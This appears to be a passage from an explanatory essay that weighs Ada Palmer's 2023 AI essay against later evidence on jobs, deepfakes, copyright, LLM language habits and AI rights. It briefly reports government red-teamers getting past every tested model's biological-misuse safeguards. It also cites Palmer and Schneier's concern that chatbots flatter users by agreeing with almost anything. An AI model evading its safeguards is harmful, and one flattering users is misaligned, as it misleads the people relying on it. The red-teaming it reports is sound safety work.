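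The strongest evidence that people are already losing work to AI concerns the young. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to compare age groups in occupations with different levels of exposure to AI. By July 2025, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late 2022 peak, while the number of older developers had kept growing. In the most exposed occupations, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

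The fall may have other causes. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a tax change made it more expensive to employ programmers. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors partly addressed this by comparing workers within the same firm, so that a bad year for the whole firm would not affect the result. They also found a similar pattern after leaving out technology firms. But a firm that is short of money may stop hiring junior programmers before it stops hiring other staff, with or without AI. The decline also began when few firms had made much use of ChatGPT, which suggests that AI did not cause all of it.

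Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025) found a similar pattern using a different method in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*. They followed about 285,000 US firms and identified those that advertised for staff to bring generative AI into their work. From 2023, these firms employed fewer junior workers relative to other firms, mainly because they hired fewer, not because they dismissed more. Firms that adopt AI may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that AI caused the change, but it makes a general downturn a less likely explanation.

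Studies of workers of all ages have found much less. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records, and found that AI had almost no effect on their earnings or hours. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, found no general rise in unemployment among exposed US workers, but some evidence that employers were hiring fewer young ones. These results are compatible, because a firm can stop hiring beginners without laying anyone off. But the data in all four studies predate the much more capable AI agents of late 2026, so the studies may understate the present effect.

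If this pattern is right, the harm differs from the one Palmer prepared for, in which workers such as scribes and typists lose a trade they already have. A graduate who never gets a first programming job has no trade to retrain from, and in most US states has not earned enough to qualify for unemployment benefits.

### Seeing through fakes

Most people have not yet learned to see through AI fakes. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 287,000 answers from 12,500 players of an online Microsoft quiz. The players told real images from AI-made ones 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 studies and found a similar rate for video, 57%.

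Practice can make people much better at recognizing AI output, at least when it is text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to judge whether a human or an AI had written each of 300 articles. People who seldom used AI for writing did about as well as chance. But when five people who often used it voted on each article, the majority was wrong about only one of the 300, even though some of the AI text had been reworded to avoid detection. This is good evidence for Palmer's claim that "experience empowers".

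AI-generated faces are harder to detect. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray and colleagues (2025) gave people five minutes of training in common flaws, such as odd teeth or hairlines. Untrained people with ordinary ability were right only 31% of the time, because the fake faces looked more real to them than the real ones. Training raised this to 51%, which is about chance. Such training may also go out of date, since developers can remove the flaws from the next image generator.

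Palmer's chuckle may be a weak defence, because a fake can influence people even when they know it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many still relied on the video when judging the person's guilt, including some who believed a warning that it was fake.

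The US midterm elections of November 2026 brought AI-made video to a mass audience. Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). The multiple is so large mainly because campaigns spent at most about $62,000 in 2024. Republican-affiliated groups placed about 90% of the ads.

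Not all of these advertisements were deceptive. Some used AI in place of stock footage, while others invented events, including a monologue that a Senate candidate in Texas never gave. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that by 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70% of which did not disclose it. The spending and the missing labels show that voters saw these videos in large numbers before most people had learned to recognise them, but not how many voters believed something false.

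Palmer also hoped that chatbots would become harder to trick than GPT-4, which she had fooled with a cover story. They have become harder to trick into answering the most dangerous requests. The UK's AI Security Institute (2025) reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its experts needed about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. But the experts succeeded with every system they tested. This progress also may not extend to propaganda, because developers have less reason to block a villain's speech, which many honest playwrights want, than instructions for making a pathogen.

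### Safety nets, likenesses and copyright

Palmer wrote that we are already preparing for the disruption, and this is most true of actors. She mentioned the fear that algorithms would harvest an actor's image without pay. Six months after the essay, following a 118-day strike, the US actors' union SAG-AFTRA won a contract that requires studios to get an actor's consent for a digital replica and to pay for it. In 2024 Tennessee gave people legal protection against AI copies of their voices, and California restricted contracts that sign away an actor's digital replica in vague terms. Ash Koosha told Rotten Tomatoes that the studio Fountain 0 had licensed ten people's faces and voices for its next film in return for a share of the profit.

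These measures protect actors from being copied, but a studio needs no one's consent to invent a performer who resembles nobody in particular. Actors who depend on small parts could lose them to such performers.

On copyright, the largest payment so far came from a lawsuit under existing law. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That is about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books, before legal fees, and authors often share it with their publishers. The sum is meaningful for writers, but the settlement doesn't fix the system Palmer complained about. The judge, William Alsup, had already ruled that training an AI system on lawfully bought books was fair use, which requires no permission or payment. The settlement therefore paid authors for the piracy, not for the use of their work in training. It was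 also a single payment for past conduct, so it gives them no continuing income from AI.

Existing copyright law may also disappoint the new creators Palmer wanted to encourage. Indie Shorts Mag's *Who Owns an AI-Generated Film?* (2026) explains that in the United States an AI-generated film has no copyright unless a person exercised enough creative control over it. This hardly matters to a student who makes an *Othello* for a class, but it does matter to someone who hopes to make a living from such films, because anyone may copy and sell the parts legally considered purely machine-made.

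Many people who work with words would gain little from any copyright reform. Schmidt's unfinished draft *AI and Copyright* (2023) argues that the language workers most affected by generative AI are translators, proofreaders, editors and people who write contracts, and that copyright gives them no significant recourse. Schmidt, a former history professor, works for an AI company and so has an interest in copyright claims against AI being weak, but the argument is sound for most of these jobs. A proofreader usually owns nothing in the corrected text. Some translators do own their translations, but they are hurt by customers using a machine for the next job, and owning past translations does not prevent that. In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 36% of the translators who replied said they had already lost work to generative AI. People who had lost work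 may have been more likely to reply, so the true share could be lower.

Events have least supported Palmer's optimism about income support, which would reach these workers whether or not they own any rights. The main US programme for retraining people who lost their jobs to imports stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022, and it had never covered jobs lost to technology alone. In July 2025 Congress did pass the kind of help Palmer had in mind, extending federal student grants to job training courses as short as eight weeks, starting in July 2026. But the same law made it harder for adults who are out of work to keep food aid and public health insurance.

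Ireland has come closest to what Palmer wanted for artists. In 2022 its government began paying 2,000 artists €325 a week in a three-year trial, and in October 2025 it promised a permanent scheme. It chose the artists by lottery from more than 8,000 eligible applicants. The trial began before ChatGPT came out, in response to the pandemic and to artists' long-standing low and irregular pay.

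## How was the essay received, and what has Palmer said about AI since?

The essay drew very little response. Maginative listed it among the anthology's first four essays but gave it only one line, which didn't describe Palmer's argument. The site also used Microsoft's label, "Empowering Creation", instead of the essay's title.

The fullest direct reply is a blog post of about 300 words, nearly a third of which are quoted from Palmer. Grace (2023), in *Can You Create Better with AI?*, agrees that AI is no more frightening than the printing press or the car, but adds that AI needs a social safety net so that it does not become "a sentient computer hell-bent on world domination". This misreads Palmer, whose safety nets are for people who lose their income. Grace argues more convincingly that people learn from imagination as well as from history, and that they might learn something about AI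 from *Star Trek* and *2001*. Palmer's essay leaves out science fiction, which is odd for a novelist, but in 2026 she made much the same point as Grace. The blog reran Grace's post in September 2023 with a sourer ending about generating content to sell ads.

Searches for the essay's title find no scholarly article that cites it, no course that assigns it and no academic reply. A full citation index might show a few citations, and many teachers don't post their reading lists, but nothing suggests the essay started a debate. It was one of twenty short pieces on a company's website and contained no new research for scholars to build on.

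The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Palmer at length on 28 June 2023, two days after Microsoft had planned to release the last of the anthology. He introduced her as a scholar of information revolutions, but neither of them mentions the essay in the interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Ada Palmer on Viking Metaphysics, Contingent Moments, and Censorship*. AI comes up once, when Cowen says he hopes Palmer can put her copy of the Roman poet Lucretius into an LLM, and she says she would love to. She has transcribed the marginal notes from 36 Renaissance copies into it, in different colours of ink.

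The essay may have found some new readers in March 2026, when Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, recommended it on X, according to Blockchain.News' *Ada Palmer’s 2023 AI Anthology Essay* (2026). It also reports that the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage praised Palmer's Terra Ignota novels, rather than the essay, as "hard social science fiction". The article is a poor guide to what either man wrote, because it mostly paraphrases them and gets the essay badly wrong. It credits Palmer with a warning that AI systems could come to challenge human authority and a call for global standards modelled on her fiction, neither of which is in the essay.

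Palmer's later interviews have been received more warmly, but for other reasons. The blog post *History Comes Alive*, for example, praises her conversation with Dwarkesh Patel for the way she places herself inside a historical moment and asks what she would have done with the information available then. Palmer's web page of essays and interviews includes several op-eds but not the 2023 essay. This is weak evidence that she no longer likes the essay, since the page is a selection and she may have forgotten to add it. She doesn't mention the essay in any of the 2026 statements below.

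### Accelerants and precedents

In early 2026, the writer Sam Matey told Palmer that people sometimes think of new communication technologies as naturally progressive, although the printing press also spread witch-burning. Palmer agreed, saying that new media are accelerants and that accelerants are "good and bad". Her answer qualifies the essay's claim that democratizing expression "always" helps to democratize power, because a technology that speeds up every movement does not guarantee which of them will win.

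Palmer probably hasn't changed her mind. In 2022 she had already described the Klan's use of the mimeograph as part of her Early Adopter effect, so the essay looks like the exception, a short, hopeful piece written for a hopeful collection. The word "accelerant" is also a little too neutral for her theory, in which a new medium at first most helps people shut out of the old ones.

Palmer also told Matey that people live in "precedented times", since the digital revolution is coming in stages, as print did. This is almost exactly the essay's opening argument. But the stages she listed were the computer, the internet, the mobile phone and social media, without AI, and the conversation also covered climate change and the Borgia popes. Her remark is about the whole period, and quoting it as a verdict on AI would be a stretch.

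*The Agentification of Scientific Research* (2026), a physicist's essay that is not a reply to Palmer, takes nearly the opposite view. It presents AI as the third great change in how information works on Earth, after life and human language. Earlier technologies stored, moved and retrieved information but left people to interpret it and make judgments, which LLMs have begun to do too. Both views could be right, since Palmer's precedents concern how people react to a new medium, and people may react to AI in familiar ways even if the technology is unfamiliar.

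Palmer also told Matey that people find it emotionally satisfying to fear the end of the world, and that a news industry that depends on crises feeds despair, which makes some people give up and others want to burn everything down. The remark about despair repeats the essay's warning against fatalism. She and Matey were discussing climate and population, and neither mentioned AI, so her remark about the end of the world doesn't necessarily apply to fears of human extinction from AI.

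Palmer's views on censorship are harder to reconcile with the essay. She told Cowen that a tool for censoring one thing can also be used to censor others. As an example, she said several countries set up controls to keep bad language out of the first talking pictures, and officials later used the same controls against discussion of communism. She told Matey, more broadly, that people should not create a power that would be terrible in their opponents' hands during some future crisis.

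In the essay, though, she looked forward to chatbots that require the outline of a play before they write a villain's speech. A machine that checks a playwright's intentions before it helps is just the kind of power she warns about, and a company or government could use it against other plays. Palmer did not apply her rule to chatbots in either interview. She could answer that refusing to write something is not the same as banning it, which is fair while playwrights have other ways to write, but less so as more people rely on a few companies' models.

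### Learning to talk from machines

Palmer's sharpest criticism of AI is in *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources*, an article she wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier. It was first published in *The Guardian* in April 2026 and also appears on Schneier on Security. They argue that developers train LLMs on writing and on scripted speech from film and television, but on hardly any of the unscripted conversation that makes up most human language. They also say that people who talk to these models or read their output will pick up the models' habits, and that training newer models on text from older ones strengthens those habits.

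Palmer and Schneier expect this to affect manners as well as style. They cite a 2022 study in which children who gave orders to Siri and Alexa at home became curt with people too, and research from the University of Coruña that found a narrower vocabulary and less varied sentence lengths in machine-made text. They also worry that chatbots make users too sure of their first ideas by agreeing with almost anything, and that the chatbots' confident tone makes ordinary doubt feel like a personal failing.

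Their best argument comes from history. Cicero wrote about 10% of all surviving Latin, but his works contain 70% of the surviving uses of the word "republic". By those figures, he used the word about 21 times as often per word of text as all other surviving authors combined. A reader who took surviving Latin as a fair sample would conclude that Romans in general cared as much about the republic as Cicero did. An LLM trained largely on social media could similarly make people seem more quarrelsome than they are, because social media preserves arguments but not the reconciliations that follow in person.

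This differs from the essay on where the danger lies. In 2023 Palmer wrote that the dangers of ChatGPT "do not lie in the technologies themselves", and all her remedies were changes to the institutions around it. She and Schneier now find dangers in the models themselves, in the text that companies train them on and in the instructions to agree with users. That is much closer to Acemoglu's position in the anthology, that developers should build something different. Basic income and copyright reform would do nothing about this problem, while better training data might. Palmer could still say that choosing the training text is a human decision, and so a matter of policy in a broad sense. Since Schneier co-wrote the article, it is unclear exactly how far her own view has moved.

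It also complicates what Palmer wrote about students in the essay. She compared the college essay to the quill and warned that mourning such changes distracts people from the great things they could make with better tools. In the article, Palmer and Schneier report that students who use AI for assignments often say they have trouble expressing what they think. These students don't realise that people often find out what they think by writing or saying it. A chatbot can take over that work, which a word processor leaves to the student, so the comparison with the quill fails on what matters most to a teacher. The film project she proposed in 2023 could avoid this problem if students had to work out why their three versions of a scene differ.

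Palmer and Schneier go too far in places. They write that an LLM will not "even ask helpful questions as a friend would", but in one of their own examples ChatGPT answers a question about someone called Beth with a list of questions, though they are stiff and nobody would say them aloud. A teacher can also tell a chatbot to ask a student questions instead of writing the assignment.

Some evidence supports the first step of their argument, that people pick up the models' language. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found that words associated with AI became more common in unscripted spoken English after 2022, while their synonyms showed no clear trend. A change of topic alone should have raised both. The researchers left open whether AI caused the shift or whether the words were spreading anyway. The finding also doesn't show that people pick up worse manners or misplaced confidence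 from the models. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, quotes the researcher Hiromu Yakura's warning that "humans could lose language diversity", but describes the effect of LLMs on language and thought as still unclear.

The article got more notice than the essay had. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, an internet research centre, publicised it in *AI learns language from skewed sources* (2026), and it drew 17 comments when Schneier reposted it in July on his blog, Schneier on Security, as *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak*. One reader objected to how often the article uses "will", and suggested that people might instead invent ways of talking that LLMs can't follow, as teenagers do with their parents. Another thought chatbots should sound less human, so that people would keep the two ways of talking apart. A third recalled how strongly early BBC radio had influenced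 English pronunciation, a precedent of the kind Palmer usually looks for. A fourth was more worried about company policies that make chatbots refuse or reword requests about sex, which is close to the danger one would predict from Palmer's rule about censorship.

### First contact, rights and liability

In her 2026 conversation with Angus Hervey for Fix The News, Palmer discussed whether an AI system could have a mind, which the essay had not addressed. Hervey began with the biologist Richard Dawkins, who had decided after three days of talking to the chatbot Claude that it was conscious. Palmer thought Descartes would have wanted to work on the system and learn how it operated from the bottom up, rather than trust the experience of talking to it.

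Hervey later asked Palmer whether the rise of LLMs would have made her write Terra Ignota differently. Palmer said she had "kind of underestimated" how quickly people would greet each new system as the artificial mind that science fiction had promised. She thinks many people long for first contact with another intelligence. They also grew up expecting robots and moon bases by 2000, and the disappointment left them eager to believe that at least one promise was coming true. She was talking about her novels, so this doesn't amount to a retraction of anything in the essay.

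Her explanation gives a reason why people might believe too soon that a machine has a mind, but it can't prove them wrong. People can also have a motive to deny that others have minds, and Hervey gave an example. In 1550 the Spanish crown held a debate on whether Indigenous Americans had rational souls, and Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda argued the side that would have made it easier to enslave them. If AI systems did have minds, the people who profit from their work would have a similar reason to deny it.

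Palmer did not rule out machine consciousness. When Hervey raised the neuroscientist Anil Seth's view that only living things can be conscious, she recalled a *Star Trek* episode in which the crew overlook a silicon creature because their scanners detect only carbon-based life, then openly dodged the question. She thinks consciousness comes in layers and degrees, so it shouldn't be treated as a yes-or-no question. Aristotle separated appetites, passions and reason, and Montaigne described how parts of his mind came back one at a time after a blow to the head. For an AI system, she would ask what happens when someone switches parts of it off, and how much it saves and passes on to itself. These tests are harder than conversation, which an LLM can pass by producing persuasive sentences. She doesn't say which layers would be enough for a machine to deserve rights.

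Palmer takes AI rights seriously. In American robot stories of the 1940s and 1950s, "robot laws" usually kept robots from harming people, while in Osamu Tezuka's manga *Astro Boy* they were civil rights laws. Tezuka used robots to teach Japanese children about racism and fascism at a time of heavy censorship. Palmer admires that tradition but fears that AI companies will exploit it. She argues that a company may escape liability for the harm its product does if the product counts as a person with rights.

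Giving AI systems rights would not by itself free their makers from liability. Employees have rights, and their employers still usually have to pay for harm they do in the course of the job. A company would escape liability only if lawmakers or courts also made the AI system liable in its place, and a system with no money of its own could not compensate anyone. So a legislature could protect AI systems from mistreatment and keep their makers fully liable. Palmer had already complained in the essay of monopolies and of the "megacorp" that grows rich while artists struggle, but her worry that companies could use a good cause to avoid liability is new.
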